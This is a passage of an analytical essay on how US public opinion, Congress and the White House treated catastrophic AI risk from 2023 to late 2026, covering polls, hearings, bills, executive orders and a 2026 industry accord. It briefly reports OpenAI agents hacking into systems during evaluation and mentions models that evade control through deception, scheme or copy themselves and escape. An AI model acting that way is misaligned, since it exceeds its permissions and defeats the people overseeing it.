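Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, shows that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Young people's views again changed most, with the share rising from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Gallup's series starts in 2023, so it cannot show whether opinion had changed that year, but Monmouth's similar question suggests that it hadn't.

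YouGov's question is the only one in regular use that is specifically about extinction. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults in November 2023 and found that 43% were concerned. According to YouGov (2025), the figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% again in June. These changes are modest for samples of one or two thousand. The series began days after the pause letter, so it shows what happened after the peak but has no earlier level for comparison. People were roughly as concerned about extinction in June 2025 as at the end of 2023, long after the surge in online searches had ended. The drop in searches therefore does not necessarily mean that people had changed their minds.

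Several polls in September 2026 found widespread fear of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival in future. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, and several outlets reported the results under headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The figures in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) are a little less dramatic than such headlines suggest, because the majority includes the 26% who saw a "moderate" risk. Another 20% saw a significant risk, and 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

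These polls have the same weakness as YouGov's first one. Public First started interviewing the day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and while current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone. Quinnipiac also asked a different question from Monmouth, so the difference between Monmouth's 55% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 doesn't show an 18-point rise.

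Americans were also "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans, said Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, similarly found that most people worried AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more people worried about what humans would do with it.

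### A change between the parties

In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried about AI than liberals were. Business Insider reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Joe Biden's saw AI as a threat to humanity. YouGov found that 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending the human race.

This had changed by September 2026, when the figure was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern in the country as a whole was probably higher than in 2023, unless moderates had become less worried, but the increase came almost entirely from liberals. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap between the parties, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of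 Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

Wasil and several of his readers had feared in 2023 that the subject would become partisan, and on these questions it had, though on others the parties remained close. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump's voters and the same share of his opponent's thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News found that people's views did not closely follow party. The division was clearer over what to do, with 58% on the left and 44% on the right supporting a pause. Blaze Media suggested that politicians might have encouraged this division, since Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence that month and Trump had rejected the idea. If so, the window had moved further for Democrats than for Republicans, which a single national percentage would not show.

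### What local politicians thought

All these polls are of voters, while Overton's model is about politicians. Hardly anyone has asked a large sample of politicians the same questions before and after ChatGPT. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) did so for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveying 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

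| Officials who thought the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

They also became more pessimistic about AI's overall impact up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive impact and 55% a negative one.

This survey is better evidence for the 2023 claim that the Overton window had moved than any of the polls that strategists cited, because it has a baseline from before ChatGPT and its respondents run for office. A minority of Republican officials favoured regulation in 2022, and a clear majority did a year later. It is much safer for a local politician to voice an idea when most of the party's other local politicians privately accept it.

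Still, the officials were endorsing regulation of AI in general. The risks they expected most often were surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and their favourite policy was stricter data privacy (80%), though 72% also wanted rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Most of them (57%) thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so. Supporting regulation is easy for officials who expect others to write it. Hatz and colleagues could not rule out causes other than ChatGPT, and their second survey took place in the same weeks as the CAIS statement, close to the height of the surge. Without a third survey, nobody can tell whether the Republicans' change of mind lasted.

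### What voters chose when they had to choose

Many polls from 2023 asked people only whether they supported or opposed a proposal, and someone who wants action on AI may support whichever proposal the pollster mentions. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a better test, in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies on 10 and 11 June 2026. The policies included a temporary ban on companies building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, and safety standards requiring companies to prevent their most advanced systems from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control.

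| Choice | More popular option | Less popular option |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
| Safety standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% |
| No local data centre, or one without AI rules | No data centre, 57% | Without rules, 21% |
| No local data centre, or one with AI rules | With rules, 47% | No data centre, 38% |

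Support for much the same ban was 63% or 21%, depending on which other options people were offered. Most of those who chose it over no regulation evidently wanted some protection rather than a ban in particular. The same may well have been true of the majorities for a pause in 2023. YouGov's three wordings presented different arguments, but all of them offered only a pause or nothing. If YouGov had offered compulsory safety tests as an alternative to a pause, support for a pause might have fallen by much more than four points.

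The preference for binding rules was firmer. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Voters preferred compulsory government review of the most powerful systems to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Democrats and Republicans agreed on most of this. For example, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards over no regulation.

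The highest figures in the survey deserve the least trust. 86% of people agreed with the institute's statement that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with survey statements, and this one did not mention how the switch would work or what it would cost. Few voters like the sound of "no regulation", so it was also a weak alternative to compare against.

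The institute wants stricter rules and wrote the questions itself. It reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, which is reassuring about its samples, at least at that time. The institute's overall figure for concern in 2026, 56%, is also close to Pew's 52% from the same month. But it found concern among only 41% of voters under 35, whereas Pew found it among 55% of adults under 30. The questions and age groups differ, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about the institute's results for small groups.

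Quinnipiac, which has no such campaign, found in September that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That is only slightly more than the 82% who wanted the government to regulate AI in November 2022. In the Politico poll, 48% chose a pause over continued development, a smaller share than for any version of the question YouGov asked in April 2023. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results don't suggest that three years of warnings had made a pause more popular. Very few people in the CBS News survey wanted to stop AI altogether. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, although most Americans also wanted AI development to slow down.

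## What did the Senate hearings and forums show?

Barnett, Tegmark and MIRI all cited events in Congress as signs of change. A Senate subcommittee twice questioned well-known AI scientists and executives in 2023 about the dangers of their work, and that autumn the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began inviting experts to private meetings with senators. Unlike most polls and press coverage, this evidence concerns politicians, who risk embarrassing themselves in a public hearing.

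### What a hearing costs

A hearing puts testimony on the public record, educates senators and their staff, and can put pressure on a company, but it doesn't change the law. For a bill to become law, a committee normally has to approve it, both chambers have to pass it, and either the president has to sign it or two-thirds of each chamber has to vote to override his veto. The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate before it can vote on the bill.

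Taking part in a hearing requires little effort from a senator and carries little political risk. The chairman's staff find the witnesses, and the other members can attend, ask questions for a few minutes and leave without supporting anything. A sharp exchange with a famous executive may get them on television. Sponsoring a bill is riskier, because a bill has to state who must do what, and companies, colleagues and the president can oppose those requirements.

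Both hearings took place in the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The government's own AI safety researchers, however, work in the Commerce Department, which the Commerce Committee oversees, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). However worried its members became, the Judiciary subcommittee could not by itself advance a bill about that department's work.

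Senators can ask basic questions in a closed forum without appearing ignorant on camera. Because these forums are closed, they are poor evidence of what senators can safely say in public. Outsiders have to rely on the written statements and on what guests choose to report, such as MIRI's account of Schumer's question about doom.

### May 2023: extinction becomes a question about jobs

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the 16 May hearing with a recording in which software imitated his voice, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The witnesses were Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM.

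Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to the existence of humanity. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Altman responded by discussing jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not stated his worst fear, and Altman then said it was that the industry would do significant harm to the world. He did not elaborate, although he signed the CAIS statement two weeks later.

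Altman asked for a new agency that would license the most capable systems, and he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. But most of the discussion was about elections, copyright, privacy, children and work.

### July 2023: extinction as the main subject

Ten weeks later, the same subcommittee heard from Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed the CAIS statement. This time Blumenthal told the witnesses that they had given "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers, including "potentially even human extinction", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). He had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency.

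Amodei mentioned bias, privacy and misinformation but spent most of his opening statement on biological weapons. Anthropic had found that AI systems could already supply some of the steps in making such weapons that are missing from textbooks and Google results. He expected that systems would be able to supply all the missing steps within two or three years. He wanted new models to pass rigorous safety tests, some of them run by outsiders, before companies could release them to the public.

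Bengio asked for licences, independent audits and at least as much spending on safety research as on making AI more capable. He guessed that good regulation might make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely, but warned that some people would ignore the rules. Russell asked how humans could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He proposed that the government recall systems that broke the rules, and that developers be required to shut a system down if it copied itself or broke into other computers.

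The hearing lasted about two and a half hours, or some 22,000 words at a typical 150 words a minute. Abridged extracts about catastrophic risk and ways to prevent it, taken only from the opening statements and first questions, come to nearly 3,000 words, about an eighth of the total. The real share was probably well above that, because the extracts omit much of what people said early on and everything they said later. Someone who tried to copy down such remarks from both hearings collected only a handful from May but ended up with a partial transcript of the July session.

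The July hearing therefore did address catastrophic risk specifically, largely because of the witnesses Blumenthal chose. Privacy, misinformation and jobs also came up. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and spent part of his time asking how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips.

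Blumenthal also rejected the best-known policy proposal of the spring, a pause in AI development. "I don't think it's gonna happen", he said of the experts' call for a pause, because the industry was in a gold rush. The Overton window had moved enough for a committee chairman to talk openly about human extinction and support a licensing agency, but he still didn't think a pause was possible.

### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

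Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The eighth, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It was the only forum mainly about catastrophe, unless one counts the session on national security held the same day. Others covered subjects such as innovation, the workforce, elections, privacy and copyright.

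Schumer opened by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He had picked up the vocabulary of people who worry about extinction and was willing to use it among experts. The question doesn't show that he agreed with them, since he may have asked it only to find out how far apart the guests were.

Not all of the guests were alarmed. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularized that spring. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she compared the fear behind the phrase with the earlier worry that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought it would have been wrong to halt physics research over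 that possibility.

A weakness of the comparison is that physicists had evidence to answer the worry about black holes, while nobody has comparable evidence about machines more intelligent than people. The physicists could point out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider could produce had been hitting the Earth for billions of years.

Although Omaar was a sceptic, she accepted that experts disagreed about AGI, that policymakers could not know who was right, and that they should prepare for the risk. At the Senate, she proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, design tests for it, watch for signs that someone had built it, and plan whom to notify. Companies would take part voluntarily.

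In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap based on the forums. It called for federal spending on AI research outside defence to reach at least $32 billion a year. On safety, it asked Senate committees to work out when the government should require tests before a company releases a model, and left any legislation to them.

### From framework to bill

Blumenthal and Hawley were quicker, publishing a framework in September 2023 for a law under which an independent body would license companies that develop the most advanced AI. Two months later John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that mainly concerned AI used in infrastructure and in decisions about matters such as housing, credit and jobs. The Commerce Committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it.

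These were two of many proposals. Stanford University's AI Index counted 181 federal bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. Few AI bills have become law since, and none set safety rules for the developers of the most powerful systems. A 2025 law made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The defence act for 2026 covers how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

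On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators had many reasons to oppose the ban, including protecting children, musicians and states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on extinction. It left California and New York free to regulate the most advanced AI.

That September Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is much closer to the July 2023 testimony. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory Energy Department testing programme for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the initial cap in *Taking control*. Developers could not release such a model without complying. The department would estimate the likelihood of incidents including loss of control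 and "scheming behavior".

Yet when they presented the bill, both men talked mainly about national security, civil liberties, infrastructure and jobs. They may have thought these reasons would win more votes than a warning about losing control. Hawley's bill to keep AI companions away from children had twelve co-sponsors by April 2026, and Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) called it the most likely of the current AI bills to become law. The magazine named only Blumenthal as a co-sponsor of the risk-evaluation bill.

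### The bills of 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack, Representatives Lieu and Moran responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

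The bill resembles one of Russell's proposals from 2023, though it might not have covered the hack that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the OpenAI agents used an unreleased model and were being evaluated.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the broader FRONTIER Act the same day. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

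In the Senate, Thune, by then majority leader, and Klobuchar were revising their 2023 bill with Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee. The new draft was far more specific to catastrophe than the old one. According to Reuters, it would require companies to show they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and would let the government send its own auditors to test their products. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Nineteen days later, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks were at a standstill.

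Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slowdown were in the news during those weeks. Trump called the warnings a hoax, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could police themselves. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In Herweg and colleagues' terms, the agenda window was wide open but the decision window was shut.

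Some senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, which lets the chamber pass a bill immediately unless any senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this on 16 September with a bill requiring a kill switch controlled by the company. He warned that an AI able to improve itself might, in the worst case, escape human control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Later that month, another Republican objection stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

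Kennedy himself had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections would be impossible. His request took little of the Senate's time and imposed no obligation on any company. Even so, Kennedy, a conservative Republican, had described loss of control on the Senate floor and demanded a law against it, whereas in July 2023 the demand for a kill switch had come from a professor testifying as a witness.

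The table shows how far the main proposals had got by early December 2026.

| Proposal | First published | Main demand | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Licences for the most advanced AI | An outline for a law |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | November 2023 | Checks on AI in important decisions and infrastructure | Passed committee; talks on a tougher version stalled |
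| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Government tests before release | No vote in either chamber |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Ability to shut systems down | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Audits and emergency orders | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Introduced |
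| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | September 2026 | Kill switch run by the company | Blocked by one objection |

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. From January, they will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among Democrats on which ideas could go into a final law.

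The elections produced some evidence about what a candidate can safely say. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after calling for a pause on AI development, although his campaign focused on opposing local data centres. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's failed SB 1047, also won a seat. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That is much higher than the 1% in Gallup's September survey, but the exit poll prompted voters with the subject and combined it with electricity bills and land use.

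### No law, or a group that kept working?

More than three years after the first hearing, Congress has passed no law that binds the developers of the most powerful AI. This is some evidence that the hearings were a burst of attention rather than a durable shift, but it would be stronger evidence if Congress passed laws easily. Congress rarely passes major regulation of any industry, and it has failed to act on many lasting public concerns.

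The other reading is that the hearings left behind a small group of legislators who kept working on the problem. The later record suggests that congressional interest did persist. Hawley and Blumenthal followed the hearings with a framework and then a bill, and in September 2026 Axios reported that Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Thune and Klobuchar returned to their 2023 bill. Lieu, who in March 2023 wanted an agency to regulate AI, has become the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. In November 2026 more than two dozen representatives from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

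It is harder to show that the hearings caused the shift. Lieu made his proposal before either hearing, and he sits in the House. Hawley had been attacking large technology companies for years. Blumenthal is the best evidence that the hearings had an effect, because he took extinction much more seriously in July than in May, and two years later he backed a bill to test AI systems for loss of control. However, the CAIS statement came out between the two hearings and may have influenced him more than any testimony did.

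Such a group can also shrink. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators published a framework devoted entirely to extreme risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. Romney left the Senate the following January. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, was among the Republicans who disputed Trump's claim in September 2026 that the danger was a hoax. Politicians who no longer need votes can say things their colleagues cannot, so their remarks are weak evidence about the Overton window.

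The group's main achievement has been having proposals ready, which probably helps explain how Congress had two detailed bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. Obernolte and Trahan had already published a draft in June. But none of the bills was ready to pass, and Cruz and Klobuchar were still negotiating when attention peaked.

The executives who testified in 2023 gave up little by doing so, and later asked for less regulation. Altman had requested a licensing agency, but at a Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025 he said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that registered outside evaluators would assess the most advanced models, but the government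 would need a court's approval to block one. The court could approve a block only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's own escape.

In July 2023, Amodei had wanted models to pass their tests before release. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI argued that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to block than under current law. Anthropic replied that it would reconsider the thresholds.

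### Rules from the states

States passed the laws that do bind developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed legislation. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, creating state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

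These laws are specific, they impose duties on a rich industry, and a new governor can't revoke them alone. They are milder than what the witnesses wanted in 2023, since SB 53 does not require a licence or government approval before release. They also did not come out of the Senate hearings. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024, and SB 53 followed after the governor vetoed that bill.

The federal government could still undo these state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous and to look for ways to withhold money from those states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but an act of Congress can override one, and several of the federal safety proposals would. The Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks. Anthropic's draft would override SB 53 by name. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced,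 would bar states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports.

Supporters of a single standard argue that differing state rules are costly, especially for small companies. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association made this case at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but that a three-year block on state laws was too long for such a fast-changing technology. Trahan and Lieu now want a federal minimum that states may exceed. Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, so the effort to protect state laws could lose the bill its main Republican sponsor.

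## What did statements by Biden, Sunak and von der Leyen commit their governments to?

Unlike a single senator, a president or prime minister can sign orders, move money and propose laws with a fair chance of passing, so their warnings might lead to an agency or a budget within weeks. Three leaders spoke publicly about the dangers of AI in 2023: President Biden, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws. Sunak and von der Leyen both read out the CAIS statement. Biden said much less about catastrophe, but he was the only one of the three to place a new legal duty on AI companies that year.

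### Biden and his spokespeople

On 30 March 2023, the day after the pause letter reached the press, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she replied that the administration's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of the letter's concerns, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's warning that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and the reporters laughed. When he asked whether the idea was as crazy as it sounded, she again referred to the comprehensive process, using the phrase at least five times in the exchange.

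On 31 May 2023, the day after the CAIS statement, another reporter asked whether the National Security Council took the warning of extinction seriously. John Kirby, the council's spokesman, replied that AI held both promise and peril, and said "we're taking this extremely seriously" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023).

The change from laughter to a sober reply is weak evidence that the window had moved, because Doocy, unlike the second reporter, had delivered his question as a joke, and Jean-Pierre had also said in March that the administration was taking AI "very seriously". As evidence of that seriousness, Kirby mentioned a recent meeting with the heads of technology companies. On the eve of that meeting, an official had told reporters that it would deal with risks in "current and near-term AI development" (White House, *Background Press Call on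 New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*, 2023). Neither spokesperson accepted that AI might cause extinction. When someone asked Jean-Pierre about the CAIS statement, she would not say whether Biden shared the belief behind it, according to the newsletter *AI will kill us all* (2023).

Biden's own remarks were mostly about harms other than catastrophe. On 4 April he met his council of science advisers and spoke of risks to society, the economy and national security. VentureBeat's *Biden says U.S. must address potential risks of AI* notes that he did not allude to the pause letter, then about a week old. He named bias, disinformation and the loss of privacy, and compared AI with social media, which he blamed for harming young people's mental health. He said companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them (*Remarks by President Biden in Meeting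 with the President's Council of Advisors*, 2023). Asked that day if AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Miller, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*, 2023).

Biden came closer to the subject on 1 June, two days after the CAIS statement. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023), he said that he had met eight leading AI scientists, some of whom were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". He presented this as the scientists' worry rather than his own, and within a sentence he had changed the subject to bombers. Earlier in the speech he had called climate change an "existential threat", so he was willing to use such words about a danger he believed in. Later that month, in *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks* (2023), he told a meeting in San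 Francisco that he wanted to hear directly from experts.

The first promises came from companies. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed at the White House to test new models before release, with outside help, for biological and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that the agreements were voluntary and carried no penalty for companies that broke them.

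### An order that lasted less than 15 months

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it concerned everyday harms, but one section dealt with the most powerful models. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence, to require reports to the Commerce Department from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. The company had to disclose how it protected the model from theft and what its safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well.

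Biden's executive order defined the models of concern as ones that might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. This put loss of control into an American legal text in 2023, although Biden had barely mentioned it in public.

A company only had to tell the government about a dangerous model. It did not have to pass a test, obtain a licence or delay the release. No model publicly known at the time had reached the threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

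Even this made the order a target. Republicans promised to repeal it in their July 2024 platform, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Seven weeks earlier, Leicht had blamed safety advocates for failing to insulate the order from party politics. It is hard to see how they could have done so without a law, and Congress was not going to pass one in the 12 months before an election.

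The US AI Safety Institute, announced the same week as the order, did better. This small Commerce Department office tested advanced models and wrote guidance, and in March 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for it. It could not block a model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their models under agreements they signed that August. Leicht thought it was still vulnerable because it had been introduced alongside a contentious order.

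In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told its staff to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Peters and Hogwood found this kind of replacement to be common. Biden's administration had produced the executive order and the institute in the same week, but only the institute, which had an office and staff, remained under the hostile administration that followed.

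### Trump's order and the accord of September 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on the most advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It asks companies to let the government examine a model for about a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* said Trump was due to sign the 90-day version in late May but delayed after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI adviser.

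PPC Land called the logic of Trump's new order "structurally identical" to that of Biden's, because under both the government would learn about powerful models before the public could use them. Senator Warner welcomed the new order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Newsday). The two orders are similar, but their legal force differs. Biden's order required companies to submit reports but did not entitle the government to examine the models themselves. Under Trump's order, the government seeks access to the models, but companies do not have to give it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called Trump's order an important step (Fortune, 2026), which suggests that they do not expect it to burden them much.

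The order also isn't good evidence that the warnings of 2023 had persuaded Republicans. Defense One describes it as a cybersecurity measure. By then Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos, one of its models, to trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies. The administration seems to have been reacting to what new systems could do. Barnett had expected governments to become concerned in this way, whether or not anyone campaigned.

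Outsiders can't tell how thorough the reviews are, because the government has kept the framework for them confidential. On 9 September, advocates asked Trump to publish it. Their request is in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules. The administration's separate policy framework for legislation proposes no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

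On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. As IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it, each company promises four layers of control:

1. It will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and after release, and guard against cyber, biological and chemical threats.
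2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the safeguards from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the whole process.

The companies also promise controls to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. This makes the accord more specific about loss of control than anything Biden said in his 2023 speeches, and the president who signed it had just called such warnings a hoax.

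The accord is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The signatories say only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name anyone or explain its powers. When a reporter asked why the rules were not tougher, he answered that the chief executives "love" America, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

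Of the six companies, only xAI had not made similar promises to Biden. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made theirs in July 2023, and Nvidia followed that September. Microsoft was among the first signatories in 2023, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the 2026 ceremony without signing.

The US federal government asked companies for voluntary pledges in July 2023 and required reports from them that October. It dropped the reporting requirement in January 2025, and in September 2026 it was relying on voluntary pledges again. The new pledges are more demanding because they involve company boards, which Biden's did not. But a politician who champions voluntary pledges in 2026 is taking no more risk than Biden did in summer 2023.

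### Sunak's speech and the £100 million

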